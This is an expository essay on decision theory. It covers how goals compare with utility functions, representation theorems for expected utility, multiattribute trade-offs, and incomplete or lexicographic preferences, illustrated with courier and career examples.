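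In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, a planner wants to deliver four tons of tomatoes, and each ton loses a little value for every minute it is late. If we rescale their numbers, a ton is worth 20 points when delivered in the first minute and 19.5 in the second. One plan is equally likely to deliver two tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes. Another has a 40 per cent chance of delivering two tons in the first minute and a 60 per cent chance of delivering them in the second. Neither plan can deliver four tons, so the goal gives no basis for choosing between them. The first plan is better on points, averaging 39.75 against 39.4.

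An agent faces a trade-off among goals when it can meet some but not others. Someone who asks for three library books usually still wants the other two if one is on loan, but if the only goal is to have all three, getting two is as much a failure as getting none. An all-or-nothing goal is sometimes right. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., loading it without fuelling it may be worth nothing, and Haddawy and Hanks give that outcome a utility of zero.

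Partial satisfaction is about how fully an agent achieves a single goal. Haddawy and Hanks describe a depot for which anything under two tons of rocks is useless, but three tons are better than two. An agent can therefore have good reason to set a minimum, as with a goal, and still have graded preferences above it.

Incidental costs and benefits are whatever a plan uses up or produces on the way to the goal, such as fuel, time and money. If two plans are equally likely to succeed, a sensible agent takes the one with the lower cost. Planning researchers have built this into a rule that first selects the plans most likely to reach the goal and then chooses the one with the lowest cost, so cost is used only to break ties.

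Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, argue that this rule is too rigid. They imagine a person who wants to cross a river above a deadly waterfall. She can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge and cross safely, or swim from somewhere closer. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries her one step towards the waterfall. Swimming is safer the farther upstream she starts, but only the bridge is certain. Under the rule, she must therefore walk to the bridge, however small the risk of swimming from just short of it.

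The river is an imperfect example because failure means drowning, and many people would walk a long way to avoid a small chance of that. Freire and Delgado's general result is more persuasive. They proved that following the rule can mean accepting an arbitrarily large increase in expected cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of success. For example, it ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 at an expected cost of 1,000 above one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at an expected cost of 1. That is a poor trade-off if the goal is only to collect a parcel.

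Freire and Delgado instead add a fixed bonus for reaching the goal to a utility that falls as costs rise. If the bonus is large enough, every outcome that reaches the goal is better than every outcome that does not, whatever the costs. A plan with a slightly lower chance of success can still have a higher expected utility if it is much cheaper. If the utility of costs ranges from 0 to 1, for instance, a bonus above 89 guarantees that the plan with the 0.90 chance has the higher expected utility, but with a smaller bonus the cheaper plan can have the higher expected utility. So an agent who always prefers outcomes that reach the goal may still prefer a plan that is less likely to reach it.

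### Whether a trade-off needs a single scale

If an agent cares about more than whether she reaches a goal, these arguments give her good reason to make graded comparisons, but not yet to put everything on one numerical scale. Wellman and Doyle define goals by a preference relation alone, and Doyle and Wellman treat the numbers as derived from the ranking. When the results of each plan are certain, a ranking is all the agent needs. The monkey can choose the ripe bananas without knowing how much better they are. Doyle and colleagues do not even assume that the ranking is complete.

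Choosing between plans with uncertain outcomes requires more, but the courier still doesn't have to start with a number. The courier can start by deciding whether a guaranteed delay is better than a 50 per cent chance each of on-time delivery and loss. To get from that judgement to a choice between the two plans, the courier must assume that the 90 per cent chance the plans share makes no difference. This assumption is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the examples in favour of graded preferences do not establish it.

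Numerical rewards can also fail to capture a distinction that is easy to express as a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total, usually giving less weight to later rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 theorem that for some divisions of plans into good and bad, no rewards based only on the current situation give every good plan a higher total than every bad one.

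For example, suppose a driver makes a round trip and can take the north road or the south road each way. The good plans are those that use the same road both ways. For north-north to beat north-south, the reward for returning by the north road must be higher than the reward for returning by the south road. For south-south to beat south-north, it must be lower. No rewards for the separate legs can satisfy both conditions. A utility function that assigns numbers to whole round trips can, so the difficulty comes from scoring each leg separately, not from utility functions in general.

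Lexicographic preferences challenge a single scale more directly. Under them, one value always decides first, and a second value only breaks ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) suggest them in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* for agents that must put safety before everything else, or that put reaching a goal before saving time. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a high reward because the path to it is more dangerous, but when two paths are equally safe, it takes the one with the higher reward. The agent compares plans on both safety and reward, but no amount of reward can make up for a loss of safety.

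Suppose a courier cares first about not losing the parcel and only then about being on time. She would rather be an hour late for certain than accept any chance of loss. No value of v can represent her preferences. If v is less than 1, being late for certain has a lower expected utility than a plan that delivers on time with a probability between v and 1 and otherwise loses the parcel. If v is 1 or more, arriving late is at least as good as arriving on time, but she prefers to be on time.

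This courier can rank every pair of plans, and her ranking has far more than two levels. She needs two numbers for each outcome, one for whether the parcel is safe and one for whether it is on time, and she uses the second only to break ties on the first. Most couriers would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of loss to avoid an hour's delay, so she is unusual. But to show that her preferences are irrational, a defender of utility functions needs a further assumption about how rational agents compare lotteries.

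## The view that rational preferences can be written as a utility function

A defender of utility functions can start with an agent's preferences rather than with numbers. She states conditions that rational preferences should meet, then proves that a utility function can describe any preferences that meet them. Decision theorists call this a representation theorem. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* rates these theorems as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise expected utility. How compelling they are depends on the conditions, which are mild for choices between outcomes that are certain and more demanding for choices between lotteries.

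### Outcomes that are certain

Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of outcomes. We can define the utility of an outcome as the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If a courier prefers an on-time parcel to a late one and a late parcel to a lost one, then a lost parcel has utility 1, a late parcel 2 and an on-time parcel 3.

For any two outcomes X and Y, this method gives u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so u(X) ≥ u(Y). If X ≽ Y is false, then by completeness Y ≽ X, so by transitivity Y is at least as good as everything that X is at least as good as. Y is also at least as good as itself, but X is not at least as good as Y, so u(Y) > u(X).

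If either condition fails, the count misrepresents the agent's preferences. Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, so each option gets the number 2, as if he were indifferent between all three. The job seeker's goals left two of her four possible jobs unranked against each other. Each of those two is at least as good as only itself and the badly paid job with long hours, so both get the number 2, although she does not consider them equally good. No other numbering would work, because three numbers cannot each be greater than the next in a cycle, and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

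Counting also fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. If the agent can put them in a list, we can give the first outcome a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and define the utility of an outcome as the total weight of everything it is at least as good as. But no list can contain every instant at which a parcel might arrive, so the proof needs another condition for outcomes like these.

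In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have an ordinal utility function when the options are combinations of a finite number of measurable quantities. Preferences are continuous if they never reverse suddenly as one option gradually changes into another. More precisely, if the options x₁, x₂, x₃, … converge to x and each is at least as good as y, then x must be at least as good as y. Likewise, if y is at least as good as each of them, then y must be at least as good as x.

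Continuity helps us assign utilities to combinations of delay and fuel. Suppose a delivery is 10 minutes late and uses 5 litres. A punctual delivery on 5 litres is better, and a punctual one that uses an enormous amount of fuel is presumably worse. Since preferences cannot jump from better to worse, there must be an amount in between, say 10 litres, at which the courier is indifferent between the punctual delivery and the late one. We can find this amount for every combination of delay and fuel, and use it, with a minus sign, as the combination's utility.

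Continuity is enough to guarantee a utility function but is not always necessary. A courier who cares only about meeting a noon deadline has preferences that violate it. A delivery that is late by any amount, however small, is as bad as one at one o'clock, while a delivery at noon is better. A discontinuous utility function still represents these preferences, with the value 1 for deliveries by noon and 0 for later ones. Lexicographic preferences over two continuous quantities also violate continuity, but they have no utility function.

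### Four axioms for lotteries

An ordinal utility function cannot rank the courier's two plans, because their outcomes are uncertain. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed uncertain outcomes by imposing four axioms on preferences between lotteries. In the table, L, M and N are any lotteries, and ~ stands for indifference. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result.

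| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | The comparisons form a consistent order. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank. | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1 |

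The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities. For example, an even chance of getting a ticket that has an even chance of winning must be as good as a one-in-four chance of winning. This rules out an agent who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, unless we describe the suspense as part of the outcome.

Continuity for lotteries means that an agent would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in exchange for an improvement. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car. This is good evidence that most people's preferences are continuous over ordinary risks, but it doesn't show that someone who really would refuse every such risk is irrational.

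The independence axiom allowed the courier to ignore the 90 per cent chance of punctual delivery that the two plans share. The usual argument for the axiom is that the choice of plan makes no difference in the shared cases, and in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the shared ones are no longer possible. Independence is nonetheless the most disputed of the four axioms, and many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

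### From the axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them as maximising expected utility. When the number of outcomes is finite, we can construct the function in five steps:

1. Rank the outcomes from the worst, W, to the best, B. Completeness and transitivity make this possible. If the agent is indifferent between all of them, give them all the same number and stop.
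2. Give W a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. For each outcome X, find a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X for certain and the lottery pB + (1 − p)W. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Let u(X) = p.
3. Check that only one p will do. If p is higher than q, the lotteries pB + (1 − p)W and qB + (1 − q)W differ only in a share p − q of cases, in which one gives B and the other gives W. By independence, the agent prefers the higher chance of B. By transitivity, X cannot then be as good as both lotteries.
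4. Take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with the equally good lottery between B and W. By independence, no replacement makes the whole better or worse, and by transitivity the final result is as good as the original.
5. Add up the chances of B. If the original lottery gave X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, the new one gives B with probability q₁u(X₁) + … + qₙu(Xₙ) and otherwise gives W.

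The sum in the last step is the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as some chance of the best outcome, B, and its expected utility is that chance. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of B, she ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

We can measure v, the utility of delivery an hour late, in the same way as the traveller's utility for Bangkok. The best outcome is delivery on time and the worst is a lost parcel. Suppose the courier is indifferent between a certain one-hour delay and a gamble that delivers on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses the parcel. Then v = 0.8.

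Plan A is then as good as a 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.98 chance of punctual delivery with loss as the only alternative. Plan B offers a 0.95 chance, so the courier should choose Plan A. For the party cake, the courier might be indifferent at p = 0.1, which would make Plan A worth only 0.91. Once we know v, we can rank every other plan with these three outcomes. For the passport, a plan that is on time with probability 0.85, late with probability 0.14 and loses the parcel with probability 0.01 has an expected utility of 0.962, between Plan A and Plan B.

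The two end points of the scale were arbitrary, as with the traveller's cities. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number a and add the same number b, every expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. But once we have chosen the two end points, the agent's indifferences determine every other utility.

### When the probabilities are not given

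The courier knew the probability of each outcome, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit usually has only her own opinion about the weather. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed that preferences can determine probabilities as well as utilities. In his theory, an agent chooses between acts, and each act has a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences between acts meet his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

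Preferences can reveal probabilities. Suppose the mountaineer would rather win a prize if the day is clear than win it if it is not. She must think a clear day is more likely than not. To estimate the probability more precisely, we can compare the bet on a clear day with bets on three coin tosses, whose eight possible results she considers equally likely. If she prefers the bet on a clear day to one that wins on five of the eight results, but not to one that wins on six, she puts the chance of a clear day between 0.625 and 0.75. More tosses would narrow the range. One of Savage's axioms ensures that states can always be divided finely enough for this. Another, the sure-thing principle, serves the same purpose as independence by letting the agent ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome.

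Savage's result requires the agent to rank a very large set of acts. His axioms assume that an outcome is equally good in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "drinking lemonade in hot weather" has to be a separate outcome. But Savage also assumed that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act, so some act results in "drinking lemonade in hot weather" even in a state where the weather is cold. It is hard to see why a rational agent must have a preference about that act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without such acts, but in it an agent's preferences may fit more than one probability function.

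### Putting a price on trade-offs

When outcomes differ in several ways, measuring the utility of each one separately is impractical. Ten levels each of delay, fuel use and damage to the parcel make 1,000 outcomes. Judging each attribute on its own and adding up the results would be much easier, and an agent can do this if a precise condition holds.

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the others if the agent's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, points out that the trade-offs between the two attributes then don't depend on the others either. Delay and fuel, for example, are not preferentially independent of a parcel's contents if a courier would burn an extra litre of fuel to save ten minutes when delivering ice cream but not when delivering books.

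Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three attributes matter, preferences are continuous and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, we can represent the agent's ranking of certain outcomes by adding up a separate number for each attribute. Lotteries require more. An attribute is utility independent if the agent's preferences between lotteries over that attribute alone do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney showed that, for three or more attributes, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function must then have either a multiplicative form, in which the attributes interact, or the additive form

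u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

Here each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best, and the constants kᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a courier's deliveries all arrive safely and differ only in delay, from 0 to 60 minutes, and fuel use, from 2 to 12 litres. We can test whether the additive form fits by asking the courier to compare two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of no delay with 12 litres of fuel used or a 60-minute delay with 2 litres. The second gives an even chance of no delay with 2 litres or a 60-minute delay with 12 litres. Each delay and each amount of fuel has the same probability in both lotteries, so a courier with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. A courier who especially wants to avoid a delivery that is both late and wasteful would prefer the first lottery and needs the multiplicative form.

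Suppose that the courier is indifferent here and in every similar comparison, and that each extra minute and each extra litre are as bad as the one before. We still need the constants. If a punctual delivery on 12 litres is as good as a 0.75 chance of the best of both and a 0.25 chance of the worst of both, the constant for delay is 0.75 and the constant for fuel is 0.25. The utility function is

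u = 0.75 × (60 − delay)/60 + 0.25 × (12 − fuel)/10.

One minute of delay costs 0.75/60 = 0.0125 and one litre costs 0.25/10 = 0.025. The trade-off rate is therefore half a litre per minute, which is the most fuel the courier would burn to arrive a minute earlier. We can use the function to compare three routes:

| Route | Delay | Fuel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 minutes | 9 litres | 0.7000 |
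| Back road | 20 minutes | 6 litres | 0.6500 |
| Short cut | 0 or 30 minutes, equally likely | 6 litres | 0.7125 |

The courier would use up to five extra litres of fuel to save ten minutes. The motorway saves ten minutes and uses only three extra litres, so it is better than the back road. The short cut is better than either, and the courier could not have worked this out from a list of goals such as "be punctual" and "save fuel".

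The rate need not be constant. If each minute is worse than the last, the utility of delay might be 1 − (delay/60)². The courier would then use about a sixth of a litre more fuel to save a minute ten minutes after the deadline, and about five sixths of a litre fifty minutes after it. The constant for delay is three times the constant for fuel because the whole range from 0 to 60 minutes matters three times as much as the range from 2 to 12 litres, not because delay itself is three times as important. If we widened the range of delays to two hours, the constant for delay would rise to about 0.86, but the rate would still be half a litre per minute.

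Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned these results into a practical method in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Keeney's survey describes how Yntema and Klem measured twenty US Air Force pilots' utility functions for the safety of a landing, based on cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose one situation from each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the choices matched the functions satisfactorily. Keeney measured the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Massachusetts and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. She had no scientific training, but he found that the questions went smoothly. These cases show that people can answer the questions the method requires, at least about work they know well. They are weaker evidence that the answers describe preferences people already had,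 since the questions may have helped to form those preferences.

### What the theorems leave open

An agent need not calculate with utilities to satisfy the axioms, any more than the shopper who compared only prices.

Utility does not measure felt satisfaction either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever an agent can properly average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose someone would rather keep her savings of $1,000 than exchange them for a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. If $0 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $10,000 must have a utility below 5. She may refuse because the larger sum would bring her little extra satisfaction, or because she hates taking risks, even though the money would make her much happier. Her choices, and so her utility function, could be the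 same in both cases.

The theorems also do not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an equivalence, so one can consistently accept both the axioms and expected utility or reject both. A defender must argue for the axioms separately, for example by showing that an agent who violates transitivity can fall victim to a money pump. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) argues that equivalences can still help even economists who want only to predict behaviour, not change it.

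### Does a representation explain or justify anything?

Some philosophers argue that the theorems achieve much less than their defenders think, even if we grant every axiom. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. Similarly, an agent may not be maximising expected utility even if we can represent it as doing so.

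They illustrate the point with a case in which a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match what he believes and wants. Such a mind may be impossible, but ruling it out requires a psychological claim about how preferences depend on beliefs and desires, and the theorem does not supply one.

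The same gap affects the argument that we ought to maximise expected utility. It assumes that our preferences ought to meet the axioms, and the theorem shows that a utility function can represent any preferences that do. It follows only that we ought to be representable as maximising expected utility. Suppose drinking a glass of fine whisky would best satisfy Jones's desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He has broken none of the axioms if his preferences are those of some possible teetotaller who maximises expected utility.

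To close the gap, a defender could assume that when an agent's preferences meet the axioms, the functions in the theorem describe her real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if this assumption is a factual claim, there is no evidence for it, because real people regularly violate the axioms and nobody has observed the psychology of agents who never do. They add that if it is true by definition, anyone who has utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so it makes no sense to tell her that she should.

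Another difficulty is that expected utility is never the only representation. We can replace each of the courier's utilities u for the passport with 10 to the power u, which gives 10 for on time, about 6.3 for late and 1 for lost. We then raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results, instead of averaging. Plan A scores about 9.5 and Plan B about 8.9, and this rule ranks every other pair of plans the same way expected utility does. The gap between late and lost is four times the gap between on time and late on the original scale, but less than one and a half times as large on the new one. We cannot tell from the courier's choices which scale, if either, measures strength of desire. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses the same problem for beliefs, since any preferences that maximise expected utility can also be represented by beliefs that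 are not probabilities, combined with a different rule. Whether such alternatives describe different minds or are only different notations is disputed.

One can answer the objection by arguing for expected utility without a representation theorem. In her survey chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes an argument by Richard Pettigrew for people who think that utility is a real psychological quantity. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility each option will bring. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any estimate that weights the possible amounts differently from her probabilities is further from the truth than the expected value, whatever happens. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* also starts with utilities, and uses dominance to justify maximising their expected value.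 Dominance is roughly the principle that one should prefer an option that is better however things turn out.

These arguments avoid the gap, but they depend on a scale of desire that exists before any preferences between lotteries. Many people hoped the theorems would provide that scale. Pettigrew's argument also assumes that an agent should care only about her best estimate of an option's utility, and not about how far the actual result might fall below it. Someone who thinks it rational to be cautious will reject that assumption.

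A better reply is to make only the weaker claim that an agent's preferences ought to be coherent. This implies nothing about what goes on in her mind, so it does not treat utility as a psychological quantity. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that descriptive uses of the theory require real beliefs and desires, but that normative uses require reading utilities as mere representations of preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further and recommends treating the preferences in decision models as patterns of choice even when the aim is to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires.

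Meacham and Weisberg think that this reply "gives up the game", because requiring people to act as if they maximised expected utility only repeats the requirement to obey the axioms. They are right that the theorem adds no support beyond that of the axioms, but a proof can still be informative when its premises are easier to judge than its conclusion. Few people who accept the four axioms one at a time would guess that they have agreed to rank every lottery by a weighted average. The theorem also helps to assess rival rules. If a planner always takes the plan with the highest chance of success and uses cost only to break ties, no utility function represents its preferences, so they must violate an axiom, in this case continuity.

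Coherence is a modest requirement, however. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Bermúdez, raises the worry that a theory requiring only consistent preferences cannot restrict choices in new situations. If the courier has never considered the risk that a parcel might injure someone, no earlier choice fixes the utility of that outcome, and the courier can assign it any value without becoming inconsistent. Jones can likewise keep pouring away his whisky, since his preferences are consistent with one another. To criticise him for acting against his own desires, we need a further principle that connects preferences with desires.

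## The view that some values do not fit on one scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences to meet all four axioms. An agent's preferences can be finely graded and still violate completeness or continuity, in which case no single scale represents them. Her preferences are incomplete if she cannot weigh some options against each other. They violate continuity if one value always takes priority over another, however little of the first and however much of the second is at stake.

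### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose she has thought hard about both and prefers neither. Now suppose we add $500 a year to the lawyer's salary. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, but she still does not prefer it to music. This shows that she was not indifferent between the original careers and that we should not give them the same utility. If she had been indifferent, the extra $500 would have made her prefer law.

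The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this reasoning, now called the small-improvement argument, to Savage, who hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The argument does not imply that money and music can never be compared, since a large enough raise would presumably decide the matter.

The argument assumes that someone who prefers X to Y, and is indifferent between Y and Z, must prefer X to Z. A defender of completeness could reject this and say that the person is indifferent between music and each of the two legal careers. Her indifference would then not be transitive, like that of the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. No utility function could represent these preferences either, because music would need the same number as each legal career, and the two careers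 would need different numbers.

Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that small improvements are also why completeness matters in practice. If a slight improvement to either option always settled the choice, it would make no practical difference whether we called the agent indifferent or said she had a gap in her preferences.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concluded that the two careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He thought a person could have good reasons for each career and would be justified in choosing either.

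The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but thinks the options can still be comparable through a fourth, which she calls parity. In one of her examples, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could start with Michelangelo and end with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

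That principle is the weak point. Many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step makes, as the grains of sugar do. The critic can therefore reply that comparability fades somewhere along the series. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang argues that such cases are not merely borderline applications of a vague word.

Broome (1997) argues in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* that vagueness is the better explanation. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose income we can vary. At a very high income the secure career is better, and at a very low income it is worse. In between there may be a range of incomes for which neither answer seems right. Raz holds that throughout this range it is false that either career is better, while Broome holds that it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

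Broome's argument starts at the top of the range. It seems unlikely that there is an exact income at which the secure career stops being better, so the boundary should be vague. Near the boundary, it would then be neither true nor false that the secure career is better, but false that the adventurous one is. Broome holds that if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. By this principle, the secure career would be better, so the case would not be vague. If Raz is right, then, the boundary must be sharp, which Broome finds hard to believe.

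Broome defends his principle with a story about naming a Canberra suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater, and at worst neither true nor false that Exe is greater, the suburb should obviously go to Exe. But this does not show that Exe is greater, because Exe might deserve the suburb only for having some claim to being greater when Wye has none. Other philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they weaken Broome's case.

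These views are about which career is better, whereas completeness is about what an agent prefers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On this analysis, if law and music are on a par, a person can rank either above the other without making a mistake. To reject completeness as a requirement, a critic must add that a person may also leave the two unranked. That is plausible, because nothing about the careers requires her to prefer one.

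She must still choose when her options are unranked. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. Only the second, weaker rule lets her choose in this case. Chang rejects that rule for truly incomparable options because she thinks a choice needs some positive comparison to justify it, though parity is enough. The weaker rule may also allow a sequence of choices that leaves the agent worse off.

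### Several utility functions at once

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Duarte (2026) records in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* that Aumann thought the other axioms were also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents.

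Giving up completeness does not mean giving up numbers. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences between lotteries meet the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in the set.

If L has the higher expected utility under some functions and M has it under others, her preferences do not rank the two. In the special case where her preferences are complete, one function is enough.

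Suppose the courier cannot settle on a value for v, the utility of delivery an hour late, but is sure it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The set then contains one utility function for each value in that range. Expected utility changes at a constant rate as v rises, so we need to check only the two ends.

| Plan | Expected utility if v = 0.4 | Expected utility if v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: on time 0.90, late 0.10 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
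| Plan B: on time 0.95, lost 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Improved Plan B: on time 0.955, lost 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Slower Plan A: on time 0.89, late 0.11 | 0.934 | 0.967 |

Plans A and B are unranked because A is better if v is above 0.5 and worse if v is below 0.5. The improved Plan B is better than the original but is also unranked against Plan A, as in the small-improvement argument. Plan B would be better than Plan A for every v in the range if its chance of success rose above 0.97.

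The courier must compare plans one utility function at a time, because comparing only their ranges would lose information. The ranges for Plan A and its slower version overlap, even though Plan A is better for every v below 1. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity either.

A set of functions does not settle the dispute between Raz and Broome. The table is the same whether we read each function as a permissible way to weigh the outcomes or as one way of making the vague phrase "at least as good as" precise.

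The set also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide our would-be lawyer's career. Under the first arrangement, heads means law and tails means music, each with an extra $500 a year. Under the second, heads means music and tails means law, both without the extra money. The first arrangement gives her the same chance of each career and more money for certain, and Hare argues that she should take it. Yet if the coin lands heads, she compares better-paid law with music and has no preference. If it lands tails, she compares better-paid music with law and again has no preference. It can therefore seem that she has no reason to prefer the first arrangement. But every utility function in her set gives that arrangement a higher expected utility, because each values the extra money in both careers.

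The same approach works for uncertain probabilities. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes a model by the economist Truman Bewley in which an agent has one utility function but several probability distributions. The agent finds one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. Suppose v is 0.6, so that Plan A is worth 0.96, and the courier knows only that Plan B's chance of loss is between 3 and 5 per cent. Plan B is then worth between 0.95 and 0.97, so the courier cannot rank the two plans.

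In a rival model, one favourable distribution is enough to make an option at least as good as another. This makes preferences complete again but no longer transitive. Plan B would be exactly as good as both a plan worth 0.955 for certain and one worth 0.965 for certain, although the courier prefers the latter.

Vector payoffs, which are lists with one number for each respect in which options differ, are a natural way to represent options that differ in several respects. A job might have one number for pay and another for free time. One job dominates another if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. Like the job seeker's goals, dominance does not rank a well-paid job with long hours against a badly paid one with short hours. Simon's 1955 paper had already considered such payoffs, with a separate aspiration level for each number, so an agent could find a satisfactory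 option without deciding how much pay an hour of free time was worth.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone with such preferences who has to pick one option from every pair. They suppose that she combines the numbers using weights that vary slightly each time. She may then choose the well-paid job on Monday and the one with short hours on Tuesday. An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will think she is trying to maximise it and making mistakes, although her underlying comparisons have not changed.

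### When one value always comes first

Raz also considered someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and is indignant at the suggestion. He thought that refusing to compare companionship with money was part of what it is to have such a relationship. He rejected the explanation that this person ranks companionship above any amount of money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

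Other philosophers think that some values outrank any quantity of others, which they call lexical priority. On one such view, killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people mild headaches. Lexicographic preferences have this structure and can be complete, so they raise a different problem from incomparability.

No utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over two values that vary continuously. Suppose a courier rates each delivery's punctuality and the parcel's condition on separate scales from 0 to 1. She always prefers the delivery with the parcel in better condition and uses punctuality only to break exact ties. Suppose some function u(c, t) represents her preferences, where c is condition and t is punctuality.

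1. For any condition c, she prefers the most punctual delivery to the least punctual, so u(c, 1) is greater than u(c, 0). The numbers between these two form an interval for c.
2. If condition d is better than condition c, she prefers even the least punctual delivery in condition d to the most punctual in condition c. So u(d, 0) is greater than u(c, 1), and the interval for d lies entirely above the interval for c.
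3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Choose one fraction from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, every condition has a different fraction.
4. We can arrange all fractions in a single list, so we could also list all the conditions from 0 to 1.
5. No such list exists. Given any list of numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a number that differs from the first entry in the first decimal place, from the second entry in the second, and so on. That number is not on the list, so the function u cannot exist.

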